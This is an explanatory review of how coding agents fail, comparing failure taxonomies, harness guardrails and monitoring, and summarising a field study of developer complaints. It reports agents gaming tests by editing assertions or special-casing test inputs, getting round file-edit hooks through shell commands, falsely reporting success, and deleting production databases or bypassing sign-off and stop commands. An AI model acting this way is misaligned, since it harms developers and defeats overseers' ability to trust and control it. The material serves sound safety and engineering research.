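# How coding agents fail, and whether guardrails in the harness prevent failures better than monitoring

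## What is a coding agent's harness, and where can it act on a failure?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project through a surrounding program called the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, changes it, runs the tests and reports back, often without anyone approving each step.

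A run can fail because the agent doesn't finish the task, or because it does harm along the way, such as deleting a directory, weakening a test, or sending a password to the wrong address. Teams try to limit these failures with written rules for the model, checks that can stop an action before it runs, and monitoring of actions that have already run. People disagree about whether the checks do more good than the monitoring, and settling that question starts with understanding what happens during a run.

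### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex CLI. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the project, the current directory and, last, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command to run. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

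One request can set off hundreds of calls, and the prompt grows with each one. The harness must therefore also keep the prompt within the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

The model only produces text. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, divide each step among three layers: the model chooses the next action, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system or a remote service carries it out. A tool call has to pass through the harness to reach the agent's environment, meaning the files, processes and services the tools act on, so the harness can refuse the call before anything changes. But the harness can check only the command it hands over. An approved command may start a script that rewrites a hundred files, and checking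 the command won't necessarily reveal that.

### What belongs to the harness

Since early 2026, the usual shorthand has been that an agent is a model plus a harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and identified seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context handling, safety and permissions, sub-agent coordination, and support for extensions. The safety part varies enormously, so the fact that an agent has a harness reveals very little about its protection. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, the safety part consists of limits on cost and steps. Codex combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits the files, network addresses and credentials the agent can reach.

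De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter definition, under which a harness must run a loop, offer tools, manage the model's context, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. De Macedo also separates the agent harness from the evaluation harness, a program that runs an agent against benchmark tasks and grades the result. Papers on coding agents often involve both, and some call the agent harness a "scaffold".

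The line between model and harness is somewhat blurred. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now train leading models inside particular harnesses, so some of what looks like the model's own behaviour reflects the harness it trained with.

### Guides and sensors

Birgitta Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) divides the harness into an inner part, which the vendor builds, and an outer part, which a team adds for its own project. It sorts the controls in the outer part into guides and sensors. Guides, such as a file of coding conventions, a how-to document, or a script that sets up a new project correctly, steer the agent before it acts. Sensors observe what the agent has done and return feedback so that it can correct itself. Böckeler argues that an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and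 that one with only guides never finds out whether the rules worked.

Controls of either kind can be computational or inferential. Computational controls, such as tests and type checkers, are ordinary programs that run quickly and give repeatable results. Inferential controls use a language model, for instance to review a change, and are slower, more expensive and less predictable. Böckeler would run the fast checks before a commit (the step that records a change in the project's history), the expensive ones after the change has joined the shared code, and some continuously, to catch gradual decay in the code.

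Böckeler drew this mental model from practice, without experiments to support it, and makes only limited claims for it. Computational sensors reliably catch structural faults such as duplicate code or missing test coverage. Neither computational nor inferential sensors reliably catch a misdiagnosed bug, a feature nobody asked for or a misunderstood instruction.

The scheme also doesn't specify whether a control can block an action. Böckeler lists a check that runs just before a commit as a sensor, alongside tools that only report, even though such a check may be able to reject the commit.

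### One bug fix, six points of intervention

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and one test fails because of the bug. The agent can repair the code, or it can edit the failing assertion, the line of the test that states the expected result. If it edits the assertion, the test passes but the bug remains. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses this case to illustrate an abnormal run.

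Recent models do take this route. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small Python tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, and told them not to modify the test file. Qwen3.7-Plus edited the file in 18 of 120 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9. Two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol never edited it, but GPT-5.6 Sol did something subtler in 103 of 120 runs, writing code to satisfy the wrong test. No honest solution could pass every test in these tasks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary bugs.

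The earliest place to intervene is a rules file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness copies into the prompt. One line might forbid edits to the test directory. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes such files as context, not enforced configuration, so the model can ignore the line and make the edit anyway.

The harness can next act after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. At this point it can run a hook, a program that the harness starts automatically at a fixed point. For example, a hook can compare the path of the file to be edited with a list of protected paths and cancel the call if it matches. The harness then tells the model why the call was cancelled, and the model may try another way, such as a shell command that rewrites the same file. Anthropic warns that a hook tied only to the file-editing tools will miss such a command.

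A sandbox enforces restrictions through the environment in which programs run. If the test directory is read-only, no program inside the sandbox can edit it. But some tools may run outside the sandbox. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers need their own safeguards. Agents can also cheat without editing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made test files read-only in tasks where, as in Ozer and Nti's, a test contradicted the specification. The agents could still write code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer it expected.

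After the edit, a sensor can run the tests. In this example, the suite passes because the agent changed it, so that sensor misses the failure. A better check would run the original tests from a clean copy, or list every changed file and compare the list with the request. This check cannot undo the edit, but its message may lead the agent to restore the test within the same run.

A gate at the commit can reject any change that includes the test directory. The altered test is already on the developer's disk, but it does not reach the shared code. The gate counts as prevention if the harm is the spread of a corrupted test, and as monitoring if the harm is the edit itself. The difference hardly matters for a text file under version control, because restoring the file takes seconds. But a gate at the commit offers no protection against a deleted database or a leaked credential.

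Last, a person or another model can read the trajectory, the full, ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls and results. A reviewer can see, for example, that the agent changed an assertion after failing twice to repair the code, while a check on a single call covers much less of the run. But the team may have shipped the bug by the time anyone reads the log. The value of this after-the-fact monitoring depends on how soon someone responds and what they can still fix.

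### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Researchers use "guardrail" both for text that the model reads and for code that blocks actions. Dai and Wang's guardrails are text. When the agent is about to change a test, their system loads an instruction to leave the assertion alone and fix the code, unless the task calls for a corrected test. They say these instructions don't change permissions or intercept anything. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench*, use the word for checks that intercept each proposed tool call and pass it, block it or send back a correction. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one set of rules for coding agents, also uses it for mechanical checks. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explicitly limits the word to the mechanical kind: "A real guardrail needs to be deterministic".

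A *written rule* is a constraint given to the model as text, in a prompt or a file, that the model may not follow. An *enforced guardrail* is a check, run by the harness or the environment, that can stop an action whatever the model decides. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) makes the same distinction between files and gates. Under these definitions, AgentGuard's results are evidence about written rules, despite the system's name.

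A check can be enforced without following a fixed rule, and in this respect the definition differs from Anthropic's slogan. Naik and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge each call, and Claude Code lets a team write hooks that leave the decision to a model. The model's verdicts may be wrong or inconsistent, but the check counts as enforced because the agent cannot ignore the verdict and proceed. A prompt that asks a person for permission before a command runs also counts.

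### How to read the numbers

Studies of guardrails and monitors report several measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and tampers with a test in 50 of them. A monitor flags 60 runs, 40 of them correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| Recall | correct flags ÷ all bad runs | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
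| False-positive rate | wrong flags ÷ all good runs | 20 ÷ 950 = 2.1% |

Precision depends heavily on how common the failure is, so a monitor with a very low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If the agent tampered in only 5 runs of 1,000, the same monitor would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 21 good runs, and its precision would drop to 16 percent.

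A false positive from an enforced guardrail is a false block, which stops legitimate work. Naik and colleagues tested their checks on agents for office tasks such as email and customer service, not on coding agents. Of 429 scenarios that the agent had passed without the checks, 2 failed with them, a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Of 151 scenarios that it had failed without the checks, 30 succeeded with them, or 19.9 percent. This is a recovery rate, not recall, because the agent may still fail a task after a check correctly spots a bad call.

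Whether a rate is measured per scenario or per tool call matters as much. Naik and colleagues' rate is per scenario. If a guardrail wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of tool calls and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 39 percent of runs with 100 legitimate calls.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure, because it requires knowing how many failures the monitor missed. Zhong and colleagues built tasks that no agent could pass without cheating, so every pass was a known case of cheating. Monitors based on language models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the simpler programming tasks and 42 to 65 percent on tasks drawn from larger projects. Failures in ordinary logs are not labeled, so people have to read a sample of the runs that the monitor let through.

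Those people may disagree about what counts as a failure, or about which kind it is. Simple percentage agreement flatters them when one label dominates. If two annotators each mark 10 percent of runs as failures at random, they will agree on 82 percent of runs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agreed on 90 percent of runs, kappa would be only 0.44. Ozer and Nti report that a human coder and a model judge, labelling the excuses in models' answers, agreed on 98 percent of labels, which gave a kappa of 0.81. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* applies the same statistic to two coding passes over 118 agent failures. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the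 categories consistently, but they can still share the same mistake about why an agent failed.

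## How are coding-agent failures classified?

A failure taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting observed failures into them. It matters for the choice between guardrails and monitoring because teams tend to choose a fix based on how they classified the failure. If an agent deletes a database, a team that files the failure under "ignored an instruction" will probably rewrite the instruction, while a team that files it under "had more access than it needed" will take away the agent's credential.

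There is no standard taxonomy of coding-agent failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) collected more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers on agents of all kinds and merged them into six clusters. The main schemes are based on samples that mix coding agents with agents that browse the web or serve customers.

### Building a taxonomy

Most researchers draw their categories from the material instead of deciding them beforehand, an approach borrowed from grounded theory in sociology. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) began with failed runs from retail customer service, cloud incident response, and open-ended web and file tasks. Three annotators read the runs step by step and wrote a note wherever the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, even if it later recovered. Each note gave the step, the reason and an open code, which is a short description in the annotator's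 own words.

As they worked through more runs, the annotators reused old descriptions where they fitted, merged related ones into broader categories and tightened the definitions, until further runs added nothing new. They ended up with a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for telling similar ones apart. They then froze the codebook, relabelled the earlier runs with it, and applied it to 45 failed runs from other datasets to see whether the categories carried over. The work covered 170 runs and took 62.5 hours, about 22 minutes per run.

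Three annotators separately labelled the same 30 runs to measure agreement, and Cohen's kappa for each pair was between 0.87 and 0.93. Disagreements are also useful because they show where two definitions overlap. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went through more than sixteen rounds of splitting, merging and recoding before their definitions settled. The two authors who led this work also did the test coding, so their kappas, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 by category, don't show that someone new to the codebook could apply it as consistently.

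Raters can also disagree about whether a failure occurred at all, before they try to categorize it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two raters judged 35 suspected cases in which an agent's repair passed its tests but left the code insecure. They agreed on whether the case was real, partly real or a false alarm in 28 of the 35 (a kappa of about 0.63).

### Symptoms and behaviour

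A failure category can describe a visible symptom, a cause, the step where a run went wrong, the component at fault, or the harm. Most classification schemes mix two or three of these, which is one reason they are hard to compare.

Columbia University's DAPLab classified symptoms. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, in tests that ran up to November 2025, and sorted hundreds of faults into nine patterns:

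- an interface that doesn't match the request
- lost or inconsistent application state
- wrong business rules
- database errors
- failed connections to outside services
- security holes
- duplicated code
- poor awareness of the rest of the codebase
- suppressed error messages

A reviewer can recognise most of these patterns in the finished product without reading the trajectory, but the pattern doesn't explain how the fault arose. In one of the lab's examples, an agent applies a 10 percent discount to single items when the rule covers the whole cart. The agent may have misread the rule, or understood it and written the wrong formula.

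Many later schemes start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which classifies behaviour within the run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) developed it from 150 trajectories of systems of several model-driven agents, some of which work on software. After three rounds of joint labelling, the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers then used a language model to help extend the labels to more than 1,600 trajectories.

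| MAST group | Share of labels | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning |
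| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Some of the fourteen modes, such as ignoring another agent's input, need at least two agents, but most apply equally well to one. The modes are described fairly neutrally, but the group names imply a cause. For example, disobeying the specification is grouped under "system design", which someone might dispute if they think a better model would have followed it.

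*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) groups ten categories of error by the kind of activity in which they appear. Reasoning errors are using the wrong context, lacking necessary context, overlooking context the agent already has ("context miss"), and not following instructions. Control-flow errors are continuing after the task is done, stopping before it is done, and looping. Action errors are choosing a tool call that contradicts the preceding reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, and running into an error while the tool executes.

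Bi and colleagues also write each category as a formal condition. A run has stopped prematurely if

$$\neg\,\text{goalMet}(\text{output}_{\text{last}},\ \text{endReq}(H))$$

where $H$ is the history of the run and $\text{endReq}(H)$ is the set of requirements for finishing that the history contains. In words, the last output doesn't meet the requirements. The notation looks more exact than it is, because a language model decides whether $\text{goalMet}$ is true. Its advantage is that the model answers one narrow question about specified parts of the run, and a person can check the answer.

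### The step at which the run was lost

Barke and colleagues label one step per run as the critical failure, the earliest error in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. This can be very different from the first error. In one run, a browsing agent failed to fetch a document, and an earlier dataset labeled that step as the failure. But the system recovered by handing the job to a file-handling agent, which saved the document in one place and then tried to read it from a path that did not exist. The run never recovered from that error, so Barke and colleagues label it as the critical failure. A developer relying on the earlier label might work on a better fallback for browsing, which the system already had, instead of fixing the file path.

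The study's nine categories come with yes/no questions that an annotator answers before choosing a category. The table condenses the questions and gives each category's lowest and highest share of failed runs across the four sets of runs.

| AgentRx category | What the coder has to find | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The goal was right and the information available, but the agent skipped, reordered or added a step | 18.2–33.3% |
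| Invention of new information | The agent relied on a claim that no available evidence supported | 2.6–17.8% |
| Invalid invocation | The tool rejected a malformed call | 0–2.2% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent's reasoning contradicted or left out part of an output it had received | 20.5–34.1% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal or a constraint | 0–15.4% |
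| Under-specified user intent | Necessary information was missing, and the agent went ahead or didn't ask | 0–33.3% |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user wanted | 0–6.8% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked a sound plan | 0–20.5% |
| System failure | A service timed out or could not be reached | 0–14.3% |

The critical error was almost never a malformed tool call, the kind of error a harness can reject most easily. Far more often, the agent misread an output or departed from a plan it had the information to follow. However, some of these runs are old, including the retail set, which used GPT-4o, and the mix of errors may well be different for newer models.

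### The component and the harm

Other schemes classify failures by the component that would need repair. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), for example, codes published incidents by where the defect originated and safety mechanisms by system layer. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) argues that existing schemes don't jointly identify who or what was responsible, the mechanism, the workflow stage and the agent capability involved. That seems right, since a label such as "incorrect verification" identifies the mechanism and perhaps the stage, but not the capability involved or who or what was responsible.

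Harm needs its own label because the same mistake can be trivial or disastrous. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) gives each faulty run one label for the source of the error and another for its impact. The sources are a wrong tool, a wrong argument, a missed constraint, a misread observation and a failure to recover. The impacts are an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, unnecessary cost and no impact. For example, a wrong argument to a delete command may remove a temporary folder or a customer database, and these two errors would have the same source label but different impact labels.

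AgentAtlas also lists six decisions an agent must get right: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. Its third part is a list of nine trajectory categories that is quite different from AgentRx's, although Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe it as AgentRx's with minor changes in wording. The AgentAtlas list adds looping and unsafe trust of external content, and has no category for invented information or system failure. Counts under the two lists are therefore not comparable.

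Wang and colleagues classify failures by what broke down between the agent and the people around it. From 695 publicly reported incidents, they derived 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, and over time. Many of the incidents involve chatbots or voice assistants, but some involve coding agents. The scheme separates two coding incidents that a scheme based only on harm might group together, since both damaged a live system. Wang and colleagues use Replit's agent, which deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze, to illustrate insufficient control. Amazon's Kiro agent, which inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a two-person sign-off, is their example of delegated authority that had spread beyond its purpose.

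### One run, four labels

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a library and tells it not to touch the configuration files. The new version conflicts with a build setting. The agent changes the setting and runs the build, which fails with an error at the end of a long log. The agent then reports that the upgrade is complete and the build passes.

| Scheme | Label | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
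| MAST | Disobeying the task specification, and incorrect verification | Have a separate check judge the build |
| AgentRx | Instruction or plan adherence failure, at the edit | Block writes to the configuration files |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Context miss, at the final report | Show the model the build's result just before it reports |
| AgentAtlas | Source: missed constraint. Impact: wrong final state | Require approval for configuration edits, and keep a way to restore them |

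With MAST, an annotator labels the whole run and can record both the edit and the false report. The verification label leads to the stronger remedy, because the agent has shown that it cannot judge its own build.

AgentRx allows one label, and the critical step is the edit because the agent never recovered from it. The coder then chooses the label based on what the agent knew. If it knew the file was off limits, the edit is an adherence failure. If it didn't realise that the file counted as configuration, the edit is intent–plan misalignment, and the developer might respond by listing the protected files by name.

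Under Bi and colleagues' scheme, a judge collects every candidate error and selects the one that best explains the bad outcome. Suppose an agent makes an edit that breaks the build, then overlooks the error message. If the outcome is simply the broken build, the edit is a reasonable choice. If the outcome is that the developer believes the broken build is sound, the overlooked message explains it better, since the agent could still have undone the edit when the message appeared. The formal definition of "instruction unfollowing" covers only final outputs, so a judge that applies it literally could miss a forbidden edit made halfway through.

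The AgentAtlas impact label depends on facts outside the trajectory. Changing the setting in a local copy counts only as a wrong final state. If the file controls a live service, the same edit is an unsafe side effect, and approval beforehand is far more useful than a way to restore the file.

A team could adopt all four remedies, but they work differently. Blocking writes would have stopped this edit, but it wouldn't stop the agent from breaking the build by editing ordinary code. The separate build check would catch both problems, but only after the change. Showing the result again helps only if the model responds to it. If a team counts labels under a single scheme and then chooses the matching remedy, its choice depends partly on which scheme it used.

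### Several errors, hidden causes

A long run usually contains more than one error. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, Barke and colleagues marked 295 errors, nearly seven per run. A scheme that gives each run one label therefore needs a rule for choosing which error to label, and that rule partly determines how common each type of failure appears to be. Bi and colleagues found that when GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human labels in an existing dataset, the annotators had often marked the step where the trouble began, while GPT-5.1 had picked a later step on the same causal chain that decided the outcome.

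The label "unrecoverable" also depends on the agent. A stronger agent might have recovered from the same error, in which case the critical step would come later in the run or there would be none. The best solution is to record every error in order alongside the single label, as Barke and colleagues do in their dataset. A team can then count first, critical or last errors, depending on what it wants to prevent.

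A harder problem is that the cause often can't be determined from the record. In *Beyond the Agent Harness*, two language models from the same family tried to identify the origin of the defect in 20 published incidents. They agreed on 18 (kappa 0.86), but in 8 of those 18 they agreed that the origin could not be determined. Failures in closed products are even harder to classify because outsiders can't get the trajectories, and Cemri and colleagues had to leave those products out.

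When the reason for a model's choice is unclear, annotators can label the failure "undetermined." They can also define categories by observable events. Wang and colleagues did this and excluded inferred intentions from their definitions. If the harness saves each command's exit status and the files it changed, annotators can at least establish what happened, even if they can't tell why the model acted as it did.

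### Categories follow the sample

The ranges in the AgentRx table are wide because the tasks differ, so an average of the retail and Magentic-One figures would not describe either set. Missing information from the user accounts for a third of the retail failures and none of the Magentic-One failures. Blocks by policies or websites account for a fifth of the Magentic-One failures and none of the retail failures.

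The categories can also change. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It found modes that MAST lacks, and no counterpart for three MAST modes, including repeated steps, the most common mode in MAST's own data. Failures in coding projects can differ as much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) first labelled experimental agent runs with a taxonomy that omitted the project's dominant failures, although published schemes covered related categories. The taxonomy's third version, developed from the project's own trajectories, separated failures along more dimensions.

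Researchers have tried to test for this problem. Barke and colleagues found that 45 additional runs fitted the frozen categories. Wang and colleagues sampled 280 records that their search had not selected, found 23 relevant incidents, and classified all 23 without adding a new mode. These checks are reassuring but fairly easy to pass, since someone classifying failures from a fixed list can usually find a category that fits. They also don't measure frequency. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect which incidents people reported, so they do not estimate how often each mode occurs in use.

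*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a team read its own trajectories from start to finish, take open-ended notes and group them into roughly five to ten themes. The author concedes that the evidence for this procedure is limited and that no controlled result shows it improves an agent. But it takes little effort, and the team can use a published scheme to check for anything it has overlooked.

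### Labels written by models

Reading trajectories is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it, which is also much cheaper. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), GPT-5 mini produced a complete codebook for runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, for $1.91. The paper estimates that paying a person $25 an hour to spend eight minutes on a single trajectory would cost $3.33.

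Models' accuracy at classifying failures is much less impressive. Cemri and colleagues' model annotator reached a kappa of 0.58 against human labels with only the definitions, and 0.77 with worked examples as well. Bi and colleagues tested models on 303 runs, including runs of a coding agent, each with a known error inserted. Given the whole trajectory and the list of categories, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 named the right category in only 18 to 21 percent of cases. With ten categories of roughly equal size, random guessing would get about 10 percent. Breaking the task into narrow checks raised accuracy to between 42 and 46 percent.

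An overall score can also hide a category that the judge model never gets right. In AgentRx, the judge receives a log of broken constraints along with the trajectory, and it matched the human category in 46 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the task. In the retail set, it never correctly identified an under-specified request, the largest category there and a third of the failures. A team that relied on those labels would have had no reason to make the agent ask more questions, which is the obvious remedy for these failures.

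Models may also be choosing a plausible category from the list instead of diagnosing the run. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to label short traces with and without the list. Without it, agreement with the intended label fell by about 15 to 40 percentage points. The size of the drop is uncertain because a model had written both the traces and the correct answers, and nobody had validated the step that converted free text back into categories. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several judge models disagreed on detailed failure labels even with the same inputs and definitions.

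Models can still do a first pass of the labelling, but people should label a random sample themselves and compare their labels with the model's, category by category.

### From a category to a guardrail

A category is useful for choosing a control if it groups failures that the same control would have stopped and separates those that need different ones. Wang and colleagues split two of their modes for nearly this reason. In the first, a person sees the failure but has no time to act. A Cursor agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to respond to an alert. Preventing this requires a check before the command runs, or backups the agent can't reach. In the second, someone intervenes, but it doesn't work. An agent built on OpenClaw kept deleting a user's email after repeated commands to stop, so the user needed a stop control that works outside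 the conversation.

The record also has to include what the harness could have seen before the action. A designer can turn "edited a protected path" directly into a hook, but not "misunderstood the goal", because the individual tool calls may all look legitimate. AgentRx comes closest to what a designer needs because it identifies a step, so the designer can look up the tool call at that step and check whether any rule would have caught it. But Barke and colleagues collected only failed runs, so their sample would miss an agent that finishes its task but leaks a password on the way. A team concerned with harm therefore also has to collect successful runs and add an impact label like the one in AgentAtlas.

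A taxonomy should also include failures that guardrails cause. AgentRx has a category for runs in which a policy or access restriction stopped a plan that would otherwise have worked. Many of these blocks may come from website logins and CAPTCHAs rather than the agent's own harness, but the category could still include false blocks by guardrails, which a taxonomy limited to the agent's mistakes would miss.

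Another reason to include successful runs is that they contain many of the same errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones, so a control triggered by this error would mostly affect failing runs, provided failures were reasonably common. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent. A guardrail that stopped every run with this error would catch nearly all of that model's failures but also interrupt half of its successes.

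## What goes wrong in everyday use?

Benchmark runs have a fixed task and usually no developer present to object. Two field studies from 2026 examined ordinary work, one using developers' conversations with their agents and the other using bug reports. In both, the most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction, which accounted for roughly two in five cases. But their findings on how much harm agents do differ greatly.

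### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 from 1,639 code repositories. About 12,200 sessions took place in an editor such as Cursor, and about 8,350 on the command line, mostly with Claude Code. All the developers had made their logs public, either by committing exported chats to GitHub or by opting in to a logging tool.

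The researchers counted a failure only if the developer pushed back in the conversation, so the data omits failures that developers didn't mention, including those they fixed by hand. GPT-5.4 read the sessions and flagged 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass discarded almost half of them because the quoted messages didn't support the claim, most often because it was unclear from the log whether the agent had carried out an action. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

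The table lists the seven forms these episodes took. Some episodes took more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Form | What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misdescribed the state of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
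| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code for the right task | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misread the code or the state of the system | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Constraint violations range from irritating to disastrous. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and one turned a minimal database change into a full migration. In another session, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's infrastructure changes recreated the user account pool and destroyed the existing user data. The agent then prepared changes that would have deleted the pool again. A check on planned infrastructure changes could block that deletion, but it couldn't stop an agent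 from asking for unwanted confirmation. Enforced guardrails could therefore prevent only some of the complaints in the 38 percent.

When a coding agent misreads a developer's intent, it has usually made a reasonable guess about a vague request. One developer asked for pagination, got a page that scrolled forever, and had to ask how to reach the next page. In 44 percent of the episodes where an agent misread intent, the developer had left out something important. When an agent does more than it was asked to do, it has often misread the request as well. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape, and the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's aspect ratio.

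Inaccurate self-reports are mostly premature claims of success. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working, and the agent replied that all ten tasks were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column. In about 28 percent of episodes with an inaccurate self-report, the agent also broke a constraint, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition.

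### Causes that explain rather little

Tang and colleagues also assigned each episode one or two causes.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% |
| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11% |
| Expanding the scope | 9.47% |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30% |
| Letting a default override a stated preference | 2.44% |

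The largest category of causes is a catch-all for cases in which the agent ignored a clear instruction and nothing more specific explains why. It accounts for 74 percent of constraint violations, but this mostly restates that the agent broke the rule. If we include the episodes with no determinable cause, the conversation doesn't show why the agent failed in as many as 63 percent of cases.

The smaller categories are more useful because they suggest a remedy. In 41 percent of wrong diagnoses, the agent settled on an explanation before looking at enough of the project. In one wrong diagnosis, the agent was given build errors that named particular files. It replied that the files didn't exist and blamed a stale configuration, but the developer ran the build again and got the same errors. The people who categorized the mistakes could not determine the cause of this one.

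### What the failures cost

In 90.50 percent of episodes, the failure only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust in the agent. Another 8.44 percent damaged the code or the system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 percent, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and the rest did no harm or had no visible outcome. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, such as by publishing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting the project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work. A harness could recognise these commands and hold them for approval.

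The severity labels are the least reliable in the study. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' label in 64 percent of a test sample, and the two experts matched each other in 71 percent. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions. It and GPT-5.4 disagreed mainly on whether an episode had caused easily reversible damage or only wasted effort. The researchers report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2 percent of episodes. That supports calling it rare, but the 2 percent upper bound is almost 30 times the headline figure.

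A fix is visible in 1,504 episodes, and in 91.49 percent of those the agent made it after the developer complained. The agent corrected itself unprompted in about 3 percent. An agent that repairs an error before the developer objects doesn't usually produce an episode, so the 3 percent figure understates how often agents catch their own mistakes. Agents corrected a larger share of execution errors themselves, about a fifth of those resolved, probably because a shell rejects a malformed command at once.

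Tang and colleagues argue that the low rate of damage depends on this oversight and isn't evidence that agents are safe. That seems right, because a developer who reads along can object to a bad plan before the agent acts on it, or undo a bad edit before building on it, while nobody does this for an agent that works overnight.

### Editors, command lines and change over time

Command-line sessions already involve more delegation than editor sessions, and they fail differently. Constraint violations make up half of the episodes in command-line sessions, compared with a third in editors, while faulty code is much less common. Damage caused by command-line agents was also more likely to spread beyond the code they were working on. It reached other parts of the project in 31 percent of damaging episodes, compared with 13 percent in editors, and external systems in 7.82 percent, compared with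 1.60 percent.

Developers complained less often on the command line (0.051 episodes per message they sent) than in editors (0.132). The agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the developers may have looked less closely. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause. Tang and colleagues checked whether the contrast came from combining two datasets. Within the dataset that contains both kinds of session, constraint violations still made up 45 percent of command-line episodes and 32 percent of editor episodes.

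Complaints fell by roughly 12 episodes per hundred user messages between February 2025 and April 2026, based on a fitted decline of about 0.00026 episodes per message per day. Some of that fall may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, where complaints are less frequent.

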